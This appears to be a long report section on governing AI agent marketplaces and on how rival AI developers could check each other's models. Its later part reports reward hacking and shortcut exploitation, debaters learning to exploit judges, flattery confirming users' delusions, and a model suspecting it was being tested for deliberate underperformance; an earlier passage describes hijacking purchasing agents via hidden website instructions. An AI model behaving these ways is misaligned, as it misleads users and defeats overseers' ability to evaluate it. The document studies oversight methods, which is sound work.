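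The bigger danger is that many agents fail together. Suppose a clearinghouse handles 10,000 jobs at $1,500 each, with $500 of collateral per job, and each failure costs the buyer the full fee. If 1% of the jobs fail, the collateral leaves $100,000 uncovered. If 30% of the agents run on one model and a faulty update makes them all fail the same day, the uncovered loss is $3 million, which would empty a fund built for ordinary failures within hours.

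The obvious remedy is to ask for more collateral from agents that run on a widely used model, the kind of extra charge Nasdaq didn't apply to Aas. But this gives the operator another way to favour a developer. If it asked for $700 a job from agents on one model and $300 from agents on another, many customers would switch to the second. The operator would have to publish the failure data behind the difference, and a developer should be able to challenge it.

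Financial clearinghouses can set collateral and sell off a defaulter's trades because what they hold usually has a market price. The system breaks down quickly without one, as it did in the nickel crisis, when LME Clear no longer had a price it trusted. A half-finished legal contract or a slightly wrong market report never has a market price. Chiu describes two agents that agree on an order of laboratory chemicals while each has a different purity in mind. Both sets of records show agreement at every step, and the size of the loss depends on what the laboratory does with the delivery.

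De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that some tasks are too subjective to clear. They also say clearing adds little when the buyer can easily check the result, and that a $5 job can't pay for six checkers. This leaves a middle range of valuable jobs with fairly clear requirements. Even there, netting and shared loss funds would have to wait until the buyer accepts the work or someone rules on any dispute, because until then nobody knows how much is owed.

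## Would a public operator, or no operator at all, do better?

RAILS leaves open who would run it, and every private candidate so far has had some interest of its own. A government may seem neutral because it usually sells neither server hardware nor AI models. It could take on four different jobs, and a good argument for giving it one of them may not justify giving it the others.

| Public role | What the government would do in the server purchase |
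|---|---|
| Run the venue | Own the marketplace, admit suppliers and settle the dispute |
| Supply one part | Confirm that a registered company stands behind each agent |
| Set conditions | Require a private marketplace to explain its rankings and hear appeals |
| Watch for bias | Send test buyers to the marketplace and publish the results |

A government that runs the venue holds all eight of an operator's powers, while one that only watches has to persuade or embarrass whoever holds them.

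### The case for leaving most of it to companies

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that companies will build most of what agents need without public help. Customers prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to offer spending limits, previews of an agent's actions and ways to undo them. Website owners want to block spam but let real shoppers' agents in, so they have a reason to build identity checks. Developers also have a reason to agree on protocols, because agents are more useful when they can deal with one another.

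The argument is weaker for risks that spread. An attacker who hid one malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack the purchasing agents of every company that used the same model. Few customers choose an agent because it makes everyone else safer, so Chan expects companies to underinvest in shared monitoring and emergency brakes. Such safeguards came late in finance. American regulators standardised trading halts after the 1987 crash, and Congress created a council to watch for system-wide risks after the 2008 crisis.

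Chan finds that only one job, giving agents a way to prove an official identity, clearly requires a government. The government would sign a company's digital ID and publish a key that lets anyone check the signature. Private contractors could build everything else around it. Chan wants public agencies to monitor security, neutrality and compatibility, and to step in only if they find problems. They could then regulate companies, bring them together to write standards, or set up a trusted public institution.

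Chan saw no clear evidence of favouritism at the time, whether through higher rate limits for preferred agents, secret exemptions from bot-blocking, or faster delivery of some agents' messages. The post is undated, but it mentions the agent protocol that Google published in April 2025 and none of the disputes over shopping agents that reached court that November, which suggests it was written between the two.

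Developments since then have mostly been more open than that. Amazon has blocked other companies' shopping agents while offering its own, and eBay has banned such agents altogether. Both can cite security and cost, so the blocks don't prove favouritism, but they show that owners will use their control over entry. Chan also warned that companies might stop users from moving their message histories elsewhere, and the Interoperable Context letter leaves its signatories free to block such transfers.

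No public evidence has emerged of secret rate limits or exemptions in an agent venue. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders can rarely see such things and no public agency seems to be looking for them. Chan suggests that consumer protection agencies test new agents and infrastructure. Most of these agencies have the budget for a few hundred test purchases, which could reveal a moderate bias in ranking. Without that testing, waiting for evidence could mean waiting for a scandal like the one at Nasdaq.

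### Registration and liability

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, start from the laws that trade depends on and see a larger role for the state. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects partly to tax them. Ancient Athens let only registered citizens own land or enforce contracts in court. A modern company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with it.

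AI agents have no such system. Hadfield and Koh consider building one essential and describe two ways of deciding who pays when an agent does harm.

The first is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. This is simple, but the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and users may give an agent instructions as loose as "go make $1 million". Under ordinary agency law, a principal also answers only for acts within the authority it gave (actual authority) or appeared to give (apparent authority). In the server purchase, the agent had lost its actual authority to spend more than $10,000, but if the supplier had seen a signed permission for $20,000, it could argue that the agent still had apparent authority. To settle this, a registry would need to show the agent's current spending limit as well as the buyer's name, or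 the law would have to assign the risk of an outdated limit to one side.

The second way is to make the agent a legal person, like a company, so that a supplier could sue the agent itself. The agent would need assets that a court could seize. If its owner gave it very little, a supplier that won its case would collect almost nothing.

Both options need new law. The main gap in a purely private system is that a marketplace can make its members accept liability by contract, but can't make an agent's owner liable to someone who never joined.

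Whoever keeps the register also decides how long a bad record lasts. Permanent records deter cheating, but an agent that broke one contract by accident might never find work again, and most customers may go to a few agents with long histories. If agents can erase or fake their records, cooperation may collapse. An operator that quietly deleted old complaints against one developer would give that developer a large advantage.

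Hadfield and Koh also expect that some agents will need licences, for example to work in law or finance, but they leave open whether public or private bodies should issue them. In earlier work, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license competing private regulators and set the results they must achieve. This might bring in expertise that governments lack, but companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator.

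Hadfield's work and the paper by Chan and colleagues differ mainly on how much law needs to be in place for agents before anything goes wrong. Hadfield was a coauthor of the Chan paper, which proposed linking agents to legal identities, and both works give the state a part in verifying those identities.

### What public bodies do now

In the United States, most of the relevant work is done at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance but doesn't regulate companies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February. It supports industry-led standards, looks for obstacles to compatible protocols, funds research on identity and security, and issues voluntary guidelines.

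*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a first NIST project the same month. The project would demonstrate how an organisation can identify its own agents, limit what they may do, link them to the people they act for and log their actions. At first it leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the agents a marketplace has to deal with. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the demonstration was still being planned in November.

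The US government hasn't solved the problem for itself either. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is working on the problem across borders. In a July letter (ITU, 2026), its security study group said it treats agents as a priority and asked the internet's own standards body to coordinate with it. The ITU has also announced a new focus group to produce common definitions, designs for identity and discovery, security tests and a plan for further standards. In the group's founding document, the ITU argues that no single authority can establish or enforce trust when agents cross national borders. That reasoning supports common standards, but it also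 implies that the ITU can't act as the operator.

The European Union has gone further in setting conditions, mostly through laws it wrote before agent marketplaces existed. Its Digital Markets Act applies to the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, including Amazon's marketplace. The Act bars two of the main abuses an operator can commit, which are ranking its own products above similar ones from other sellers and using those sellers' private data to compete with them. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. But the Act doesn't clearly give a shopper's agent the right to enter the store. A platform also normally becomes a gatekeeper only once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a new agent marketplace could favour its owner for years before it grew that large.

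Another EU law, the 2019 regulation on platforms and business users, applies to smaller marketplaces too. Marketplaces must disclose the main factors in their rankings, give reasons when they suspend a seller and usually give 30 days' notice before removing one. But the regulation protects only businesses that sell to consumers, so it wouldn't cover a company buying servers from another company. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it, arguing that newer laws largely replace it.

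The EU is also close to supplying the kind of identification that Chan thinks only governments can provide. Member states must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the Commission has proposed a similar wallet for businesses. An agent could use a company's wallet to prove whom it represents in any marketplace that accepts such wallets.

### India's Open Network for Digital Commerce

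None of these bodies runs a venue. Estonia comes closer with Bürokratt, which connects AI assistants across more than 18 government organisations, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). But those organisations all belong to one state and don't compete for customers.

India's Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) is a better test, although people rather than AI agents do most of the buying on it. It is a non-profit company founded in December 2021 on the initiative of India's commerce ministry, and its shareholders include public and private banks. Ministers promoted it as a way for small shops to compete with Amazon and Walmart-owned Flipkart.

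ONDC keeps the register of participating companies and writes the network's rules, but has no shop of its own. It uses an open protocol called Beckn, which splits the work of a marketplace among several companies. A shopper searches in one company's app, and a gateway passes the request to other companies' apps, which represent sellers and send back offers. The shopper's app ranks the offers, and further messages confirm the purchase and arrange delivery.

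This design takes ranking away from the central operator. A shopper's app can still favour some sellers, but a shopper who notices can switch to another app and reach the same sellers. In an agent version, the buyer's own agent could collect the offers and rank them itself. The operator would still control admission and the gateway.

The network has grown with the help of subsidies. ONDC paid apps to offer discounts, and in 2023 restaurant meals were often cheaper there than on the two big delivery apps. According to government figures, the network had handled about 326 million orders by October 2025, including about 18 million that month. Rides made up a large share of the orders, and many were booked through apps that charge auto-rickshaw drivers a small flat fee instead of a commission.

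Shopping has been harder for ONDC. After it cut its incentives, retail orders fell from about 6.5 million in October 2024 to about 4.6 million the following February, according to Indian press reports. Some of the fall was seasonal, because October is a festival month, but the drop suggests many shoppers had come for the discounts. Amazon and Flipkart kept their main marketplaces off the network. Complaints are also more complicated than on an ordinary marketplace, because the courier and the companies running the shopper's and seller's apps can each blame the others. ONDC has a common format for passing complaints between them, but a single company that controls the whole sale can issue a refund itself.

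Even a successful neutral network can leave a few companies in control of what customers see, as India's payment system, UPI, shows. A non-profit owned by banks runs UPI, which handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle more than four-fifths of them. In 2020 the operator announced a 30% limit on any one app's share, but it has postponed the limit twice, most recently to the end of 2026, because enforcing it would have meant turning away millions of users.

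### Surveillance, politics and speed

A government that ran identity checks on AI agents could learn a lot about its citizens. Flanagan (2026) asks in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what identifying an agent implies for the person behind it. If every pharmacy, bookshop and clinic sees the same agent number, they can combine their records. If each one also asks a government server to confirm the number, the government learns where the agent has been.

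Engineers can avoid much of this. An agent can show a different number to each shop, and a shop can check a signature with the government's published key without contacting the government. Withdrawn permissions are harder to handle, because a shop needs to know about a change made an hour ago. The shop could regularly download a list of all withdrawn permissions, so that nobody learns which one it is checking. A government that wanted to track people would have little reason to choose this design, so the law would have to require it. Chan notes that fear of surveillance or censorship might stop people from using a public system at all.

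A government may also have a stake in the outcome even if it sells nothing. NIST describes its initiative as a way of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which would do little to reassure Alibaba or Mistral if NIST ran a marketplace. India wanted to help its small shops compete with two foreign-owned companies, which may be good policy but isn't neutral. States can also pressure venues they don't own, as they have with Swift.

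The third objection is that public bodies are slow. The Next Web (2026) reported that the ITU's focus group would first meet in Paris in November 2026 and again in Geneva in January, and expected companies to have set their own standards before the group finished. The ITU's record gives the objection some support. The body that became its standards arm was one of the two behind OSI, the official rival to the internet's protocols. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many OSI committees were organising their own work by e-mail over the internet.

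One part of OSI did survive. X.509, the format for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, still underlies secure browsing. Identity standards change more slowly than message formats and gain more from official backing. So the slowness of public bodies is a good reason to keep them from designing protocols or running markets day to day, but a weaker reason to keep them from handling identity.

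### Registries and rules on a blockchain

Some developers want software on a blockchain to run the venue instead of a company or government. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update under common rules, so no single owner can alter an entry. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that can hold money and pay it out when its conditions are met.

An agent registry can work without an operator. In August 2025, developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed a standard called ERC-8004 for the Ethereum blockchain. It has three lists: one of agents, with each entry pointing to a description much like an A2A card, one of customer feedback, and one of results from outside checks. Anyone can register, so nobody controls admissions who could be bribed or sued.

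Nobody also stops a cheat from creating a thousand fake customers to leave praise. The standard leaves others to decide which feedback to believe, so companies that calculate scores would probably gain much of the influence a central operator would have had. Each entry is also a token that its owner can sell along with its reputation, so a customer could trust an agent for a record that someone else earned. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of such a market for reputation but don't decide whether it would be good.

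Existing registries also depend on ordinary companies. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) examined Agentverse, whose registry had more than 36,000 agents by early 2026. The registry uses a blockchain and anyone can read it, but a company, Fetch.ai, developed the platform, and an alliance of three organisations operates it. A fourth left in 2025 over differences that included governance. The platform also hosts agents, stores their messages, offers its own language model and provides the search tool, which returns at most 10,000 results. An agent can therefore have a permanent entry in the registry and still be hard to find.

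Smart contracts can enforce some rules automatically. In staking and slashing, each agent's owner deposits money, and the contract takes some of it if the agent breaks a rule. A contract could also have prevented the mistake in the server purchase. If it had held the buyer's money and checked the current limit before every payment, lowering the limit to $10,000 would have blocked the larger deal.

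But a contract can't be used to check whether the servers arrived or whether they work. Someone has to report that, and whoever does so decides who gets the money. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, tries to limit this power by giving rule-making, the work itself and judging to separate bodies. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO", a tribunal run through a blockchain. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose token the system would use. The paper illustrates the design with a worked example rather than a record of real disputes, and Ruan acknowledges that the design needs more theory to explain why everyone should accept the tribunal's decisions.

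### Many overlapping authorities

A venue with no central operator can still have authorities. Reid and colleagues use the term polycentric governance for several independent authorities working in the same area. An agent on the open internet might get its identity from one organisation, its safety certificate from another and its reputation score from a third, and deal only with agents that had the same credentials. If one authority became corrupt, agents could stop relying on it while the market stayed open.

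The idea comes from research on American cities, where many local bodies provided services side by side. In the 1970s the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods around Indianapolis. The small departments generally did at least as well as the large city force at patrols and answering calls, but it made more sense for departments to share crime laboratories. For agents, this suggests several dispute services and a common identity format. The comparison is limited, though, because police departments rarely compete for each other's residents.

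Website certificates are a closer example. Many organisations issue them, and each browser maker decides which issuers to trust. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates, one of which was used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and it went bankrupt that September. No central authority had to order the browser makers to act. But this worked because a handful of browser makers could put an issuer out of business, and one of them, Google, now issues certificates itself.

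Reid and colleagues find most of these mechanisms immature for agents. Project NANDA, which began at MIT, is assembling a registry that many institutions would run together, with reputation scores based partly on what agents report about one another. Agents could collude to inflate those scores, and no single operator would be responsible for correcting them. In an open environment, nobody can make every agent carry an ID or shut down a dangerous one everywhere. Overlapping authorities can replace a bad certifier fairly well, but they are poorly suited to an emergency that needs one quick decision.

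### The DAO reversal

Ethereum faced such an emergency in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, and that spring it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Investors would vote on how to spend the money. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any description of it.

Because of a flaw in the code, the contract paid investors their withdrawals before reducing their balances. On 17 June an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another, so the contract kept paying out against the same balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The DAO's rules locked the money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

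One side argued that the attacker had only used the code as written, and that a ledger people could rewrite was worth little. The other side thought it absurd to let a thief keep the money because of a programming mistake. Ethereum's developers first prepared an update that would have frozen the money, but dropped it when researchers found it would expose the network to attack. They then wrote another update that moved the money to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it.

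An informal vote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, went 87% in favour. Only about 5.5% of all ether took part, and a single address supplied about a quarter of the yes votes. The developers used the result to choose the default setting in their main software, so anyone who updated without changing the setting supported the reversal. Most miners, whose computers then added new entries to the ledger, accepted the change, which took effect on 20 July.

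So a system without an official operator reversed a transaction, much as the London Metal Exchange did with its nickel trades, though it took 33 days rather than hours. A court could question the exchange's chief executive and a regulator could fine the exchange, whereas the attacker and the defeated minority had no one to appeal to. But the minority could keep running the old ledger, which no nickel trader could do. In that ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, the theft still stands. That remedy wouldn't work in a hardware marketplace, because copying a ledger doesn't create a second set of servers.

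The DAO was also less leaderless than it looked. The company that wrote its code chose a group of "curators", who decided which proposals investors could vote on. In 2017 the SEC concluded that investors had depended on the efforts of that company and the curators.

Later victims did not get the same treatment. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a shared piece of code, which locked away about 514,000 ether belonging to other people, then worth more than $150 million. The owners asked for a change to release it, but a vote the following April went narrowly against them, and the money is still stuck. There may have been good reasons to treat the cases differently, since nobody had stolen this money and far fewer people had lost any. But the community had no written rule for which losses it would reverse.

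An agent market on a blockchain can have hidden operators of a more ordinary kind. Many smart contracts let whoever holds a certain key replace the code. Agents may also pay in a digital dollar such as USDC. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze the USDC at any address, and did so in 2022 after the US Treasury sanctioned the service Tornado Cash. A market that claims to have no operator should at least publish who holds these powers. It could also delay code changes by a week or two, except for urgent security fixes, so that participants who object can withdraw their money first.

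## Who should host and judge when rival AI systems check each other?

A fault in an AI model can stay hidden for months. The model's developer may miss it because its staff test for the problems they expect, or keep quiet about it because a serious problem found just before launch would cause a delay. Some researchers therefore hope for cross-checking, in which one developer's AI system tests or judges another's. A competitor's system may have different blind spots, and its owner has no reason to keep the launch on schedule.

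The host of these checks chooses the tests, runs them, decides which system is right when they disagree, and publishes the results. LMArena leaves the judging to visitors, who vote between two models' answers, but those answers don't show whether either model would ignore a spending limit.

### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all working with OpenAI, proposed a format for such checks in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Suppose a developer's system claims that its purchasing agent always obeys spending limits. An opponent needs only one record of the agent using a withdrawn permission. The judge can read that record even if they could never have found it themselves.

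Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. When two debaters who could see the whole picture chose the pixels to support competing answers, it got 88.9% right.

Later tests used harder questions. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) compared debate with three other ways for weaker models to supervise stronger ones, such as looking for a hidden flaw in code. It estimated that when the strongest model was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, supervision would succeed 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, with success becoming rarer as the gap grew.

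People seem to judge more accurately after watching a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers about little-known scientific and technical topics, and arranged the groups so that about half began with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in short written turns. Correct answers rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. When Claude argued for only one answer and the volunteers could question it, accuracy did not improve. Accuracy was highest with a weighted vote among several people, rising from 46% to 65%.

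Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved on their pre-debate answers.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had a model solve programming or logic problems and defend its solutions. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five model pairings, the critic made the judge clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong ones. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and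 the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a host could get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, which takes less work than a full debate. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the problems had answers that a computer could check.

Debate may also help in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training made models less likely to earn high scores through shortcuts. But Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Human judges have weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage, and noted that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

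The two judging experiments of 2026 did not set competing developers' systems against each other. Carro and colleagues used the same model for both sides, and Elasky and colleagues used one debating model per pairing, with a judge from the same company. Their results are very useful for choosing a judge, but they don't show that a rival makes a better critic.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025

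The best evidence about rivals checking each other comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards and published their findings on the same day in August. No neutral party hosted the exercise, so each company chose its own tests, ran them and graded the answers.

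OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

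Anthropic's tests covered misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned and o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Claude was more cautious but often flattered users, sometimes even confirming their delusions.

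The exercise gave some support to the hope that a rival would test for different things. OpenAI reported that many of Anthropic's tests resembled its own, but that others, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", covered areas less familiar to it.

It also showed why the choice of tests matters. For one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that people had found by attacking particular models. OpenAI said it had expected Claude to do well because the prompts targeted OpenAI's own models. Attackers who had spent the same time on Claude might have found its weaknesses. In a jailbreak test, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. OpenAI disclosed those errors, which had made its own model look better, but Anthropic had to rely on its competitor's honesty.

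The results came too late to affect any launch, since all the models were already public and OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic revoked access soon after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

No second exercise between the two companies has become public, although they came close to one. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on talks earlier in the year. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the proposed agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the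 other's data. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) relays a podcast's account that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

The idea still has supporters. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, called in July for leading developers to review one another's models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could do the same.

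### Why a rival's check may add less than it seems

Suppose two AI systems each miss 10% of the faults in a model. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of the faults. But if the same faults tend to fool both systems, the second catches fewer of the faults that the first missed. When each system misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

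| Second checker | Share of faults it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Faults both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Weaker but independent | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Equally good, with similar blind spots | 10% | 0.5 | 55 |
| Nearly a copy of the first | 10% | 0.9 | 91 |

The first checker misses 100 of the 1,000 faults. An equally accurate partner catches 90 of those if its misses are independent of the first checker's, but only 45 if the two sets of misses have a correlation of 0.5. An independent checker that missed 55% of all faults would also catch 45, so a host would do better with a mediocre system that fails in different ways than with an excellent one that fails in the same ways.

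The models of competing companies seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models. Models with shared characteristics made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models in general. The benefit of asking a rival may therefore shrink as the models improve.

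Newer tests also found different models making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes gave the same wrong answers to difficult science questions with high confidence, but its sample was very small and the overlap was not statistically significant.

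None of these figures can be used directly in the formula, which requires the rate at which both models are wrong. They mostly describe which wrong answer the models choose when both are wrong. The tests also used exam questions and job applications, and nobody knows whether models overlook the same safety faults as often as they share errors on those tasks. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore only an illustration.

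The Colombian test also suggests that a host should follow up a warning from even one checker rather than wait for a majority. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98%. With an exam question, nobody knows in advance which model to believe. A safety fault can be easier to confirm, because a checker that finds a jailbreak can supply the prompt for others to try.

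Following up every warning creates a lot of work. If 15 independent checkers each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound cases, about 54% of sound cases will draw at least one false alarm. Someone then has to sort the real faults from the false alarms, and if an AI system does this, it has its own biases.

In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. A judge from a third company could therefore favour one side without anyone intending it. Elasky and colleagues list other known biases, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing.

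Adding judges of the same kind soon helps very little. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, and a hundred to just under two. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI panels titled *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

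Using different kinds of AI judges helps more than adding more judges. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar AI judges, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed.

### What a host has to control

Choosing the judge is the host's most delicate power. The host could first test candidate judges on cases with known answers, hide the systems' names from them, and swap the order of the systems' arguments. People should also decide some cases, especially those where the AI judges disagree.

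Test questions have to stay secret, or a developer could train its model to pass them. Secrecy is difficult when a tester reaches a model over the internet, because every question passes through the developer's servers. A promise from the developer to delete the questions helps, but outsiders can't easily verify that it was kept. The host can also write new questions for each round and publish the old ones, so that others can check whether they were fair.

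It is even harder to hide from a model that it is being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. A host therefore needs access to the reasoning as well as the answers, and it should get the same access from every developer.

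Computing power has to be comparable too. OpenAI cites a British government test in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved its performance by up to 59%. A host that gave one company's model a small budget would make it look less capable in a ranking of abilities, but safer in a test for dangerous ones. Readers could not detect such favouritism from a report that gave only the scores.

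Even with equal budgets, results depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex program as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents. This would be convenient, and anyone can inspect the code, but OpenAI's models have probably been trained more with it than competitors' models have. A neutral host could run each model twice, once in a common harness and once in the one its developer recommends.

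Even then, the host has to decide which successes count. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. METR cut the estimate to about 6 hours after removing successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts. The correction was sensible, but a biased host could apply it to one company's model and overlook the same shortcuts in another's.

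Developers also have secrets to protect. Ehsan points out that a competitor with access to a model learns where its safeguards break, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Neutral hosting could reduce these risks considerably. A rival could give its tests and checking system to the host, which would run them in a closed environment and return only a verdict and the evidence for any fault. This would make it safer to test unreleased models, for which a warning is most useful. The host would hold the secrets of several companies, so it would need very good security.

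The last question is who may publish the results. If the tested company can block a report, the public will hear mostly about the tests that went well. But a host that publishes at once may give attackers a working method before the company has fixed the fault. A fixed delay, perhaps of a few weeks, would give the company time to fix it without letting the company block the report.

### Can developers host the tests themselves?

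Developers have the skill and computing power to test each other's systems, and the 2025 exercise shows that two of them can publish unflattering findings about each other. But neither could make the other take part again. Companies that test each other repeatedly may also learn to be lenient, since a harsh report invites one in return. Ehsan warns that mutual certification by two dominant companies could raise barriers for newcomers without making anyone safer.

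Legal risk may also discourage companies from volunteering. Musk argued that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised the alarm. This is partly an argument for cross-checking, because the risk of liability would make a warning hard to ignore. But a company that refuses to take part avoids creating a record of warnings. Ehsan concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if a rule applied to everyone. The article is investment commentary and offers no inside knowledge of why the deal failed, but its reasoning fits what happened.

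### Paid evaluators and the right to publish

An outside evaluator has no competing model, but it usually needs the developer's permission to see anything important, and often needs the developer's money too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms OpenAI used at the time. OpenAI offered to pay every evaluator, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the result. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. The contract treated all output from unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator that saw such a model do something dangerous could not have told the public without OpenAI's consent.

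In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Anthropic should not edit outside reviewers' main findings before publication, and OpenAI took a similar position days later. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what reviewers could publish as late as 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

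The companies worried mainly that reviewers working inside their offices might carry trade secrets to a competitor. That fear is reasonable, because such a reviewer could learn training methods worth far more than the contract. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It removes secret details, and reviewers may say so when the cuts are large.

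Disclosing the cuts is better than hiding them, but the company would still decide what counts as a secret. The method behind a dangerous behaviour may well be a secret, but the behaviour itself usually isn't. An arbitrator employed by neither side could settle disputed cuts within a few days. Reuters saw a contract stating that laboratories already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without consent, which suggests the companies could accept much looser terms.

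In the talks, the companies discussed banning reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. This would protect secrets, but it would make cross-checking harder because nobody could compare two companies' models from the inside. A host could keep a separate team for each company and let a small third group see both sets of results.

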